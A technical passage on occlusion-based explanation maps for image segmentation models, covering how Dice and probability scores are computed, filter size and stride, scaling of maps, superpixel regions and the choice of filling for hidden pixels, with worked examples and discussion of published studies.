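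The formula for the false-positive score counts only voxels added by hiding a region, although their wording also suggests that it penalises errors in the original mask. A large drop therefore identifies a region that keeps the mask from spreading. To explain an existing error, one would select the wrongly marked patch as $R$ and use the true-positive score.

### Hiding the object removes it from the mask

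Gipiškis observed that when the filter covers part of a foreground object, the new mask is usually the old one without the hidden region. The score therefore drops at every position on the object, and these drops give almost no information about how the model recognised it.

At the fuselage, the mask shrinks to 19,100 pixels:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 19{,}100}{20{,}000 + 19{,}100} = 0.977$$

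At the runway, it shrinks to 19,960:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 19{,}960}{20{,}000 + 19{,}960} = 0.999$$

The drops are 0.023 and 0.001, so the trivial effect is about 23 times as large. Any other filter position entirely on the airplane would give the same 0.023 if the model only removed the hidden area from its mask. The occlusion map would then show a bright airplane on a dark background, much like the mask it was supposed to explain, and only the faint spot on the runway would be new information.

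Brioso and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared ways of dividing a scan into regions. In their deletion tests, regular blocks did best on the true-positive, Dice and soft Dice scores, partly because some blocks contained the organ or lymph nodes to be segmented. They write that such blocks effectively "contain the answer" and that it is not entirely fair to compare the methods by these tests alone.

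Choosing the background as the target class reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a 640 × 427 photograph, the background around the airplane has 253,280 pixels. If the model also labels the fuselage pixels as background, the background's Dice score against the original prediction drops by 0.0018, to 0.998, instead of by 0.023. Gipiškis used the background for some of his Dice maps, which may help explain why his scores often differed only in the third decimal place.

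### Leaving the hidden pixels out of the score

The remedy is to compare the outputs only at pixels that the filter has not covered. With $F_k$ for the pixels under the filter, the drop in mean probability used by Schlegel and Hänsch is

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|A \setminus F_k|} \sum_{u \in A \setminus F_k} \left[ p_c(u; x) - p_c(u; x_k) \right]$$

They exclude the hidden area because large changes inside it could bias the result. They did the same in an earlier flood-mapping study, *On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images*. For Dice, this means removing the pixels in $F_k$ from both masks before computing the overlap. With the filter over the fuselage, 19,100 pixels remain in each mask and all of them match, so Dice is 1 and the drop is zero. The runway filter covers no airplane pixels, so its drop stays at 0.001 and is now the larger of the two.

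The score of the untouched image has to be recomputed for every filter position, over the same pixels that remain visible in the filtered image. The airplane's logits add up to 80,000 over the whole object and to 76,400 over the part outside the fuselage filter, so a program that computed the untouched score only once, over the whole object, would show a drop of 3,600 even if the logits of the visible pixels had not changed. Recomputing the score requires no additional runs of the model.

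A bright spot on the object now means that other parts of the object depend on the hidden part. If covering the cockpit made the model relabel the wings, the cockpit would still be bright. The rule fails when the filter covers the whole target region, as a 30-pixel filter can with a small or distant object, because no pixels remain to compare. The rule also excludes only the pixels directly under the filter. The logits just outside it may still change because the filter creates an artificial edge, so excluding a slightly wider area would be a sensible check.

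The correction also discards some useful information. A model might label the hidden fuselage correctly from the visible wings and tail, or it might delete the fuselage from the mask. Both give a drop of zero if the labels in the visible area stay the same.

The score can depend heavily on whether the reference mask includes the hidden area. In *Seeing Through the Tool*, a test of robustness, Ho, Le and colleagues (2026) pasted surgical instruments over polyps in colonoscopy images and compared the predicted masks with the full polyp, its visible part and its hidden part. On one of their datasets, with 40–60% of the polyp covered, MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, had a Dice of 0.640 against the full polyp, and SAM 3 had 0.618. Against the visible part alone, MedSAM, which had put much of its mask on the instrument, fell to 0.302, while SAM 3 rose to 0.724.

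In their visible-only Dice, Ho and colleagues count a prediction on the instrument as an error rather than ignoring that area, so MedSAM's score falls when it marks the instrument. They also warn that a high score on the hidden part does not prove that a model inferred the anatomy, since it may have marked too much. The prompt may also have raised that score, because each model received a box based on the outline of the full polyp, including the covered part.

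For an occlusion map, it is best to record both the drop over the visible pixels and the share of hidden target pixels that keep their label at each position. For the fuselage, these would be 0 and 0%. If the model still gave all the hidden target pixels their original label, they would be 0 and 100%.

Hoyer and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by leaving the object intact and altering only the context. The whole target region can then be scored, and the method also works for small objects. But it cannot show whether one part of an object helps the model label another, such as whether the cockpit helps it label the wings.

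### Min-max scaling, z-scores and thresholds

Differences in the third decimal place are invisible on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 1, so programs often stretch them. Min-max scaling sets the smallest drop in the map to 0 and the largest to 1:

$$D'_k = \frac{D_k - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}$$

Gipiškis reports that this scaling increased the standard deviation of his scores by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Since the scaling divides by the range, the range of raw scores in each map must have been only about 0.001 to 0.01, so his brightest and darkest regions differed by about one percentage point of Dice at most. After scaling, the map looks the same as one in which hiding the brightest region destroyed half the mask.

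The scaling also moves the zero point. If the drops in a map run from −0.002 to 0.008, a region with no effect gets a value of 0.2, and regions that worked against the prediction get values between 0 and 0.2. A reader who sees only the colours cannot tell which value separates these regions from the ones that supported the prediction.

A z-score is a region's drop minus the mean of all the drops, divided by their standard deviation. It shows how unusual the region is within its own map, but again loses the absolute size of the drop. Gipiškis set negative z-scores to zero, which blanks out every below-average region, even if hiding it had a real effect. He found that z-scores gave starker contrasts, but min-max maps were clearer and less noisy in most cases.

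Thresholds remove more from a map. Gipiškis displayed only values above 0.3 for one airplane image, so that only the most important features remained. In the invented airplane example, without the correction for hidden pixels, the same threshold would remove the runway and leave only the airplane, because the runway's drop of 0.001 is 4% of the largest drop, 0.023. The threshold is relative to each map's range, so it keeps drops above 0.0006 in a map whose values run from 0 to 0.002, and above 0.15 in one that runs from 0 to 0.5.

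Relative drops have a similar effect. The classification method in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* uses $1 - p_k/p$, where $p$ and $p_k$ are the class probabilities before and after hiding. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 then counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.45. The method then divides the map by its total, which also removes the absolute size of the map's values.

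In their deletion tests, Brioso and colleagues use a scale with more meaningful endpoints, where 1 is the score of the untouched scan and 0 is the score with every region hidden. But the scaling reversed one of their rankings. For the false-positive score, the average fall in the raw values was largest for regular blocks (0.00086), followed by whole organs (0.00045) and pieces of organs (0.00031). After rescaling, pieces of organs came first (0.82), followed by whole organs (0.71) and blocks (0.53). The raw ranking compares absolute changes, while the rescaled one compares them with the largest change that hiding could cause. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

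Rescaling is harmless if the map comes with the raw values of its smallest and largest drops and a mark for zero. Maps meant for comparison also need a common colour scale. A control helps readers judge whether the largest drop is large. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, blurring the relevant body part lowered one model's attribute score by 0.437, while random masks lowered it by about 0.08. Another model's score fell by 0.034, and random masks accounted for half of that drop.

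## Filter size, shape and stride

Filter size determines how much of the image is hidden from the model at each position and how precisely the map can locate the effect. A small filter gives a detailed map, but the model can often fill the gap from the surrounding pixels, so its score drops very little. A large filter has a clear effect, but each value in the map combines the effects of everything under the filter, perhaps a wheel, part of a door and a strip of road.

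### Small and large filters measure different things

The table uses the invented example of an airplane that covers 20,000 pixels of a 640 × 427 photograph. The fourth column assumes that the filter lies entirely on the airplane and that the model removes only the hidden pixels from its mask.

| Filter | Share of the image | Share of the airplane | Dice drop from the hidden pixels alone | Full positions without overlap |
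|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 2,688 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.023 | 294 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.9% | 12.5% | 0.067 | 96 |
| 100 × 100 | 3.7% | 50% | 0.333 | 24 |

The largest filter produces a drop more than 130 times as large as the smallest filter's, although the model still labels all the visible parts of the airplane correctly in every row. A bigger drop therefore doesn't mean that a filter size is better. Comparing sizes fairly requires a score that excludes the hidden pixels.

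Even with such a score, the filter's size changes what the map measures, not just how sharp it is. A small filter tests whether the model needs a fragment of an object's part while the rest is visible, and a large one tests whether it needs the whole part. Suppose a car's wheel fills a 30 × 30 pixel square, and the score is the mean probability over the visible part of the car. A 10-pixel filter covers the wheel in nine steps, each of which leaves most of the wheel visible and lowers the score by 0.001. A 30-pixel filter hides the whole wheel and lowers the score by 0.05, more than five times the sum of the nine small drops.

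Large filters can also miss structures with opposing effects. If a 50-pixel filter covers one structure that raises the score by 0.03 and another that lowers it by 0.03, the drop in score may be close to zero. A smaller filter that covers them one at a time would show a bright spot and a dark one.

Gipiškis found that small filters usually had little effect on the output, probably because the network can easily recreate the missing part from its context. If the model still labels the hidden pixels as airplane, the surroundings were enough to identify them, but the model may still have used those pixels while they were visible. Enlarging the filter around the same spot can reveal this, because a drop that appears only at a larger size suggests that the surrounding pixels had been compensating for the hidden ones.

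### Object size and receptive field

Whether a filter is small or large depends on what it covers. The 30-pixel filter hides 4.5% of the airplane but can hide all of a 20 × 20 pixel traffic sign, so only positions on the context or partly on the sign give a usable drop. A photograph with both objects may need two passes with different filters.

In tests of how context affects a label, the relevant size is that of the object that provides the evidence. Testing whether a rider's label depends on the bicycle requires hiding enough of the bicycle that the model no longer recognises it. A filter the size of the rider's head may leave the bicycle recognisable at every position.

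The area a filter covers also depends on whether the program resizes the image before or after applying the filter. Gipiškis sometimes shrinks images before the analysis to save computation. If a program first halves the width and height, a 30 × 30 pixel filter covers a 60 × 60 pixel area of the original photograph. A published filter size is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the image that entered the model.

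The receptive field also limits how many output pixels a filter can affect. If a filter is $F$ pixels wide and the receptive field is $R$ pixels wide, hiding one square can affect output pixels in an area up to $F + R - 1$ pixels wide. VGG-16 has a receptive field 404 pixels wide, so this area is up to 433 pixels wide with a 30-pixel filter and 503 with a 100-pixel filter. The larger filter's area is only 16% wider, but the filter can hide 6% of an output pixel's receptive field instead of 0.6%. Enlarging the filter therefore mainly hides more of the input to output pixels that the smaller filter could already affect.

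In DeepLabV3, the pooled summary reaches every output pixel, but it is an average over the whole image. A 10-pixel filter covers 0.04% of the image, so it can probably shift that average only slightly. A map made with small filters may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the scene as a whole.

### What a smaller stride adds

A smaller stride is often described as a way to get a finer map. A simplified model shows how far that is true. Take a single row of pixels, and assume that pixel $u$ contributes a fixed amount $e(u)$ to the score and that these contributions simply add up. With a stride of 1, the drop for a filter that starts at pixel $t$ is

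$$D(t) = \sum_{u=t}^{t+F-1} e(u)$$

Away from the border, $F$ positions cover each pixel, and averaging their drops gives

$$M(u) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=u-F+1}^{u} D(t) = \sum_{j=-(F-1)}^{F-1}\left(1-\frac{|j|}{F}\right)e(u+j)$$

With a stride of 1, the value at a pixel is thus a weighted sum over its neighbours, with weights that fall steadily to zero at a distance of $F$ pixels. If only one pixel matters, the map shows a triangle $2F-1$ pixels wide, which is 59 pixels for a 30-pixel filter. With a stride of 30, the map would show a single block 30 pixels wide, and the pixel could be anywhere in it. The smaller stride makes the spot wider but puts its peak on the right pixel.

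Two neighbouring positions share 29 of their 30 pixels in the row. Their drops differ by

$$D(t+1)-D(t) = e(t+F)-e(t)$$

In theory, the contribution of each pixel could be calculated from these differences, but in a real network the differences are tiny and the contributions do not simply add up, as the wheel showed. The 243,178 runs that a stride of 1 needs on the example photograph therefore produce a smooth map whose resolution is still coarser than one pixel.

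A smaller stride does prevent the filter positions from cutting a structure into pieces. With a 30-pixel filter and a stride of 30, a wheel of 30 × 30 pixels may lie where four positions meet. Each position then hides a quarter of the wheel, and the map may show nothing at all. For a structure $w$ pixels wide, at least one position is certain to cover its full width if

$$F \geq w + s - 1$$

where $s$ is the stride. This assumes that full filters reach the structure, so it can fail in an uncovered strip at the border. With a 30-pixel filter, a stride of 15 guarantees full coverage of structures up to 16 pixels wide, a stride of 10 up to 21 pixels, and a stride of 1 up to 30. The same condition applies to height. Going from 15 to 10 more than doubles the number of runs, and going from 10 to 1 multiplies it by about a hundred for another nine pixels.

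### Four filter sizes on COCO photographs

Gipiškis applied filters of four sizes to two pre-trained segmentation networks, DeepLabV3 and an FCN built on the classifier ResNet-101. The images came from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, and the segmentation task had 21 classes. He filled the filters with black, grey, white or a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7. The two networks gave similar masks in most cases. His occlusion experiments first appeared in a 2023 conference paper with his supervisor, Olga Kurasova.

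Each size had its own purpose:

| Filter | Use |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Maps from summed logits for airplane and background; a deletion curve with black squares |
| 30 × 30 | Dice maps for both networks; deletion curves for an airplane and a dog |
| 50 × 50 | Deletion curves for the same two images |
| 100 × 100 | Examples of how the FCN's mask responds to black and blurred squares |

Larger filters sometimes changed the mask elsewhere as well as cutting a hole in it. When one covered part of an airplane's fuselage, the FCN's mask spread into areas it had not included before.

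The effects of occlusion were easy to see in the 100-pixel examples. The FCN sometimes labelled a black square as an extension of the object, especially against a light background. Blurred squares seemed less likely to cause this, and the network more often recovered the part of the object beneath them. Gipiškis considers 100 pixels too large for a useful map in most cases.

A black square also distorts the map when the model labels it as part of the object. Suppose a square of 100 × 100 pixels covers sky beside a 20,000-pixel airplane, and the model labels the whole square as airplane. The mask grows to 30,000 pixels, and its Dice score against the original prediction falls to 0.8. The map then marks that patch of sky as important, though the black square caused the change. If the score were instead the sum of logits over all pixels now labelled airplane, it would probably rise, and the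 same patch would appear to count against the prediction. Leaving the hidden pixels out of the score removes this error, except where the mask also spreads beyond the square.

Small filters make the already tiny differences in Dice even smaller. If the model labels a 10-pixel square of the airplane as background and nothing else changes, the background's Dice score falls by 0.0002, compared with 0.0018 for a 30-pixel square.

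Filter size may also help explain why Gipiškis found his summed-logit maps more sensitive than his Dice maps. The logit maps used 10-pixel filters, while the Dice maps for which he gives a size used 30-pixel filters. Computing both scores from the same runs would separate the effect of the score from that of the filter, with almost no extra computation.

### Deletion curves for an airplane and a dog

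Gipiškis also tested the settings with deletion curves, which he started at the 99th percentile of the importance scores. He counted a faster fall in the curve as a better result.

With 50-pixel filters, the curves fell faster for grey squares than for black or white ones. Black gave the worst results in most cases. The area under the curve tended to shrink as the filters got smaller. The dog's curves fell faster than the airplane's, which Gipiškis attributes to the dog occupying a smaller share of the image.

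These curves show that filter size and colour can change the result, but they cover only two images, too few to establish that grey is generally the best filling or that smaller filters generally give better maps.

It is also unclear what the curves compare. Gipiškis gives a filter size for each set of curves, but he doesn't specify whether the filter that made a map also did the deleting. There are three possibilities:

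- If the same filter did both, a steeper curve could mean that grey squares produced a better ranking or that they destroyed the evidence faster.
- If one map supplied the ranking for all the curves, the comparison concerns only the deletion, and does not show which filter makes the best map.
- If the maps came from different filters but one common filter did the deleting, the curves compare the maps.

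Only the third design would support a choice of filter for making maps. The result for black squares shows why. If the model labels some black squares as airplane, those squares can keep the airplane score high during deletion, so black would get a poor curve even with a perfect ranking. Filter size creates a similar problem, because small squares can remove the selected pixels without removing as many of their neighbours.

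The object's area also makes the curves harder to interpret. Hiding an object piece by piece, in any order, will usually remove it from the mask. A map that copied the original prediction would therefore produce a steep curve, and a steeper one for a small dog than for a large airplane. A useful control would be to delete the pixels of the original mask in random order. If an occlusion map does no better than this control, there is no evidence that it contains information beyond the object's location.

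### Regions that follow the image

A square filter keeps the same shape whatever the image contains, so it often covers parts of several objects. Superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar colour, avoid some of this mixing. SLIC, a widely used method for finding them, starts from a set number of centres. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measuring distance in both colour and position, then recalculates the centres and repeats until they settle. The program can then hide the regions one after another, as it would hide each area under a moving square filter.

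The best comparison of squares and superpixels comes from image classification. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, tested more than 300 combinations of settings on three classifiers and 1,000 photographs. They divided each image into either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels, always faded the hidden regions towards the same average colour, and varied the formula that turns the model's outputs into importance values. "Segmentation" in the title refers to dividing the input image, not to the model's task.

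They also compared two ways of assigning values to pixels. In the simpler one, every pixel gets the value of its region. In the smoothed version, a pixel near a border gets a weighted average:

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

Here $w_s$ is the value of region $s$, and $M_s^p$ is how strongly pixel $p$ fades when the program hides that region. If one region has a value of 0.10 and fades the pixel by 60%, while its neighbour has a value of 0.02 and fades it by 20%, the pixel gets a value of 0.08.

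To rate a map, Pihlgren and Främling deleted pixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and averaged the class probability over each series. The rating is the difference between the two averages, so higher is better. The table gives the ratings in percent, averaged over the other settings. They used the CIU formula only when hiding one region at a time or all regions except one, so the results in its column are the most comparable to those of a sliding filter.

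| Regions and values | Four other formulas | CIU |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per region | 14.6–15.8 | 11.6 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.5–17.8 | 14.4 |
| Superpixels, one value per region | 17.1–18.0 | 15.7 |
| Superpixels, smoothed | 17.6–18.8 | 16.8 |

Within each row, the four formulas differ by at most 1.3 points. Without smoothing, replacing the grid with superpixels adds 4.1 points for CIU and between 2.2 and 2.9 points for the other formulas. Smoothing helps the grid more than the superpixels, perhaps because superpixel borders already tend to follow real edges. These results support the claim that the choice of region deserves more attention than the choice of formula. Pihlgren and Främling kept the filling constant, so the results do not show whether it matters.

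The gain from superpixels may not be as large in segmentation. A superpixel that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette when it is filled with one colour. A segmentation model might still recognise a grey dog-shaped region as a dog, or place the mask border along the artificial edge. A square that cuts across the outline hides part of it. Superpixels also vary in area, so a larger drop may come from a larger region. A single superpixel may also merge a dark tyre with the shadow beneath it.

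The algorithm that draws the regions becomes another setting. *XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) explains organ masks from MedSAM with LIME, which hides combinations of superpixels and fits a simple model to the results. The paper tests three superpixel algorithms, SLIC, QuickShift and Felzenszwalb, and each produces a different heatmap. Some of its analyses combine maps made at three superpixel scales, so that the result depends less on any one division of the image.

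Regions can also be irregular without following the contents of the image. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) replaces the squares in RISE with the cells of a Voronoi mesh, which are polygons formed by assigning every pixel to the nearest of a set of scattered points. The aim is to improve maps made with large hidden regions. Polygons avoid the horizontal and vertical edges of a grid, but they can still cut through an object such as a wheel. Where anatomy is known, whole organs can serve as regions, as in the CT study by Brioso and colleagues.

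### Skipping everything outside a region of interest

Alzubaidi and colleagues also used a square filter, but only where they expected it to affect the segmentation. Their system, XAI-CLIP, first locates the organs in an abdominal scan with a vision-language model, which relates images to written descriptions. It then moves a 64 × 64 filter in strides of 32 pixels, skipping positions that do not touch the located region. At each remaining position, it records the change in Dice between MedSAM's new mask and its original prediction.

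The running time per slice fell from 401 to 151 seconds on one computer and from 308.5 to 94.4 seconds on another, savings of 62% and 69%. Skipping positions should save time, but the size of the saving is harder to explain. Alzubaidi and colleagues report that the number of positions fell from about 10,000 to between 500 and 2,000, but the number of arithmetic operations fell by only 13%. Every run of the model takes about the same number of operations, so 80–95% fewer runs should have cut operations by far more, unless finding the organs took most of the operations saved.

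The starting figure of 10,000 positions is also inconsistent with the filter settings. The images are resized to 224 × 224 pixels, so a 64-pixel filter with a stride of 32 has only 36 full positions. Even an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels would have only 961. The measured times may still be correct, but the filter settings cannot explain the reported reduction in positions.

They also report that guiding the filter raised Dice from 0.68 to 0.99, an improvement of 44.6%. They define Dice as the overlap between the original mask and the mask predicted under occlusion, so a higher value means that hiding the chosen regions changed the mask less. This is not evidence of a better explanation, because an occlusion experiment is meant to find regions that do change the mask when hidden. Elsewhere they describe Dice as overlap with the ground truth, so the meaning of the gain is uncertain.

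The restriction depends on finding the right region. The vision-language model that finds it had a Dice score of 0.64 for the liver, 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas. Alzubaidi and colleagues wanted only approximate locations, and a 64-pixel filter that touches the region at one edge still covers much of its surroundings. But if the model misses most of the pancreas, XAI-CLIP may skip filter positions over it.

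Losing the context outside the organ is the more serious problem. In their RISE maps, importance was lowest inside the organs and rose towards the surrounding tissue. They suggest that MedSAM relies more on boundaries and context than on the texture inside an organ. If so, a filter that stays near the organ will miss part of the evidence, and its map may look cleaner because the rest of the image was not measured. A sparse pass over the whole image, followed by a denser one where the drops are large, would save time without assuming where the evidence lies. It could still miss small structures that fall between the filter positions in the first pass.

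### Matching the filter to a complete structure

One way to choose the filter size is to match it to the period of the signal. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, did this to explain a classifier that recognises faults in a mains voltage signal. They slid a window along the signal, set the values inside it to zero and recorded the drop in the class probability. The window was 64 samples long, exactly one cycle of the voltage. This is the shortest window that removes a full period of a repeating disturbance. A shorter one leaves part of a cycle behind, and the classifier's response then depends on which part.

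They could test their choice of window size because their signals were synthetic, so they knew where each disturbance began and ended. The overlap (IoU) between the highlighted interval and the true one was 0.632 for a window of 16 samples, 0.668 for 32, 0.716 for 64 and 0.712 for 128. Overlap increased until the window held a complete cycle, then levelled off. The share of the map's total importance that fell inside the true interval varied much less, from 0.678 to 0.691, so the benefit of a larger window depends partly on the metric.

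The same experiments show the drawback of a long window. For spikes, notches and impulsive transients, all much shorter than a cycle, only between 1% and 3% of the importance fell in the right place. Chen and colleagues attribute this to both the classifier and the window's resolution. Their stride of 8 samples could not solve the problem, because each position still hid 64 samples.

Images have no fixed cycle, so the principle does not transfer directly. The closest equivalent is the smallest part whose complete removal would test the question, such as a wheel, a window or a bicycle. The size of that part in pixels changes with its distance from the camera. No experiment has tested the principle as systematically on segmentation models.

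Researchers often choose the filter size by inspecting the resulting maps. Li, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, explained networks that measure the difference between two medical images. They used an 8-pixel filter for images of blood vessels in the retina and a 32-pixel filter for knee X-rays, both with a stride of 8. They chose these sizes as a compromise between spatial sensitivity and noise. The smaller filter suits thin vessels and the larger one suits a joint. However, choosing a size by how the maps look can favour maps that confirm what the researcher expected.

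The condition $F \geq w+s-1$ gives a starting point for choosing the filter size. Suppose a wheel fits into a 40 × 40 pixel box in a 640 × 427 photograph. With a stride of 10, the filter must be at least 49 pixels wide. A 50-pixel filter takes 2,280 runs, or just under two minutes at 50 milliseconds per run. At the best position, 36% of the area it hides lies outside the wheel's box. With a stride of 25, the filter must be at least 64 pixels wide. A 64-pixel filter takes only 360 runs, or 18 seconds, but 61% of the hidden area lies outside the box. A smaller stride thus improves resolution indirectly, because it allows a smaller filter to cover the whole structure.

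One filter size is rarely enough to interpret a map. Schlegel and Hänsch used three in their flood-mapping study, and a second test of the wheel could use a 25-pixel filter. If the bright spot shrinks to the hub, the model probably depends on the hub. If the spot disappears, any half of the wheel may be enough for the model, or the drop at 50 pixels may have come from covering the road and bodywork around the wheel. Placing the 50-pixel filter beside the wheel, where it covers similar surroundings but not the wheel, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

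## What replaces the hidden pixels

A neural network needs a value for every input pixel, so a program that hides a region has to fill it with something. The drop in score is the difference between the model's score with the original content and its score with the filling in place. If the region contains a car's wheel, a black filling means the test compares the wheel with a black square, and a blurred filling means it compares the wheel with a vague dark patch. With a generated filling, the comparison is with whatever an image generator would put between the bodywork and the road.

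A simple model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every unit of average brightness under the filter, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the filter covers a patch with a brightness of 180. Hiding the patch lowers the score by 1.8 with a black filling and by 0.52 with mid-grey (128), but raises it by 0.75 with white. The same patch therefore seems to support the prediction strongly, support it moderately or work against it. With the grey filling, a patch with a brightness of 128 would cause no drop, although the model uses brightness there as much as anywhere else.

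### Constant colours and the meaning of zero

The simplest filling is a constant, often zero. In an unprocessed photograph, zero is black. Many networks, however, expect images with the training set's average colour already subtracted, and in those images zero stands for that average. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the average for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a slightly warm mid-grey. If two papers both report using "zero", one may therefore have used black squares and the other grey.

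A segmentation model may classify black squares as part of an object. The average colour is less extreme, but it also resembles some real content. For example, a grey square over grey asphalt changes very little, so the road may look unimportant even if the model relies on it.

In other kinds of data, a constant can have a definite meaning. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000. Filling an organ with zeros would replace it with something close to soft tissue. Brioso and colleagues instead use −1024 HU, the value scans commonly have outside the body, because it represents air and adds no false dense tissue. They also use it in their deletion tests. They acknowledge that it can still produce out-of-distribution images, since patients don't have spleen-shaped pockets of air. Lungs are already mostly air, so replacing them with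 −1024 changes them less than it changes the liver, and a map may therefore understate their influence.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) replaces hidden pixels in images of handwritten digits with the value of the empty background, rather than the average value, which would have marked the whole background as important. This keeps the map on the digit, but hiding an empty area then leaves the image unchanged, so the map can't show whether a classifier recognises a 3 by the gaps that distinguish it from an 8.

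### Blur, shuffled pixels and patches from other images

Other fillings keep some properties of the original and destroy the rest.

| Filling | What it keeps | What it destroys or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Nothing from the hidden region | Destroys all content; adds a flat area with sharp edges |
| Blur | Average colours and large shapes | Destroys texture and fine outlines |
| Shuffled pixels | Every pixel value, in the same quantities | Destroys shapes and texture; adds grain |
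| Patch from another image | Natural texture, but none of the hidden content | Adds unrelated content, perhaps another object |
| Generated content | What the surroundings imply | Destroys details that the surroundings do not imply |

Blurring works well on small or thin structures, such as a traffic sign or the spokes of a wheel, but does little to a large, even area. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that blurring fails to remove something like a mountain. Blurred sky still looks like sky, so a model that depends on the sky may give the same output after blurring.

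Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence different fillings leave behind. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a segmentation model to outline each bird and replaced everything inside the outline. A classifier named the correct species or type of bird in 92.3% of the original photographs. This fell to 26.4% when a blur replaced the bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with random noise. The grey filling contains no trace of the bird, so the classifier could use only the silhouette and the surroundings. The lower figure for generated background suggests that the silhouette contributed.

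They also blurred entire photographs with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. These results concern classification, but in segmentation too, a small drop under a blurred filter may only mean that the blur left enough of the region visible.

Shuffling the pixels under the filter tests whether their arrangement matters. If half the filter covers a white wing and half covers blue sky, shuffling mixes the two into white and blue dots and removes the edge between them. Shuffling plain sky changes almost nothing. A patch from another image has realistic texture, but its content is random. A square of grass in the middle of the sky could lower the airplane score because sky is missing or because the grass suggests a different scene. Using many patches reduces the influence of any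 single one.

### Removal as averaging

These fillings have a common formal description. Let $r$ be a set of replacement pixels, $x_k^r$ the image with $r$ under the filter at position $k$, and $q$ the distribution that supplies $r$. The score without the hidden region is the average over all replacements, and the drop is the difference from the original score:

$$S_{\setminus k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[S(x_k^r)\right], \qquad D_k = S(x) - S_{\setminus k}(x)$$

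In practice, a program draws a limited number of replacements, runs the model on each and averages the scores. With a constant colour, $q$ always supplies the same pixels, so one run is enough.

The formula averages the model's outputs, which is different from giving the model an average image. Suppose the region is black in half of all images and white in the other half. The average colour is a grey that never occurs there, and the model's output for grey may be far from the average of its outputs for black and white. Filling the region with the average colour takes less computation than averaging the outputs, but it can be a poor approximation.

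Covert and colleagues, who describe 26 explanation methods as different ways of removing inputs, add that after true removal the score may depend only on the pixels that remain. Two images that differ only under the filter must then get the same score. Filling the region with a constant meets this condition, and so does filling it with a patch chosen without looking at the hidden pixels. Blurring fails because the blurred square still depends on the original one, and shuffling fails for the same reason. Blurring can still test whether the model relies on detail, and shuffling whether it relies on arrangement, but a small drop in the score from either does not mean that the model could do without the region.

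Another option is to train the model with blanked-out regions, so that it learns to treat a particular value as missing. Covert and colleagues show that filling the hidden pixels with zeros can then approximate a prediction from the visible pixels alone. An existing segmentation model would have to be retrained, and the map would explain the retrained model instead of the one in use.

### Values that ignore the surroundings and values that fit them

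In marginal sampling, the distribution $q$ does not depend on the visible pixels. Replacements can be copied from the same location in other images, for instance. In conditional sampling, $q$ depends on the visible pixels, so the replacements are limited to what could plausibly appear next to them.

Suppose a filter covers a patch of sky beside an airplane, and the patch could contain either sky or grass. The airplane score is 0.90 with sky there and 0.50 with grass. Across all photographs, that location shows sky 30% of the time, but given the blue pixels around it, sky is 98% likely. The two averages are

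$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.62$$

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.892$$

The drop is 0.28 with marginal sampling, which shows that the model reacts to what is in the patch. With conditional sampling the drop is only 0.008, so the patch added almost no information beyond what the visible sky already implied.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied this idea to classifiers with a sliding filter. Their method, prediction difference analysis, extends an older technique that removed one input at a time. For each filter position, the program

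1. takes a slightly larger square around the filter;
2. draws new pixels for the filter, given the visible pixels in the larger square;
3. runs the classifier and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has ten results;
4. averages the ten class probabilities;
5. compares the average with the original probability.

For photographs, they mostly used a filter of 10 × 10 pixels inside a square of 14 × 14, and drew the replacement pixels from a multivariate normal distribution, which describes how the values of neighbouring pixels vary together. The replacement pixels therefore fit the narrow frame around the filter, but the method cannot take into account that the frame is, for example, part of a wheel.

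They compared probabilities by their odds. With $p$ for the original probability and $p_{\setminus k}$ for the average after removal, the weight of evidence is

$$\text{WE}_k = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p_{\setminus k}}{1-p_{\setminus k}}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives 1.17, and a fall from 0.999 to 0.990 gives 3.33, although the second fall in probability is much smaller. The logarithm keeps changes visible when the model is very confident. The same measure could work for segmentation, with the mean probability over the target region in place of $p$, but Zintgraf and colleagues tested only classifiers.

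In their examples, conditional sampling produced maps that were more concentrated on the object. Marginal sampling also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, as in a photograph of a saxophone. A region stands out under conditional sampling only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. This is a stricter meaning of importance than most heatmap readers would assume.

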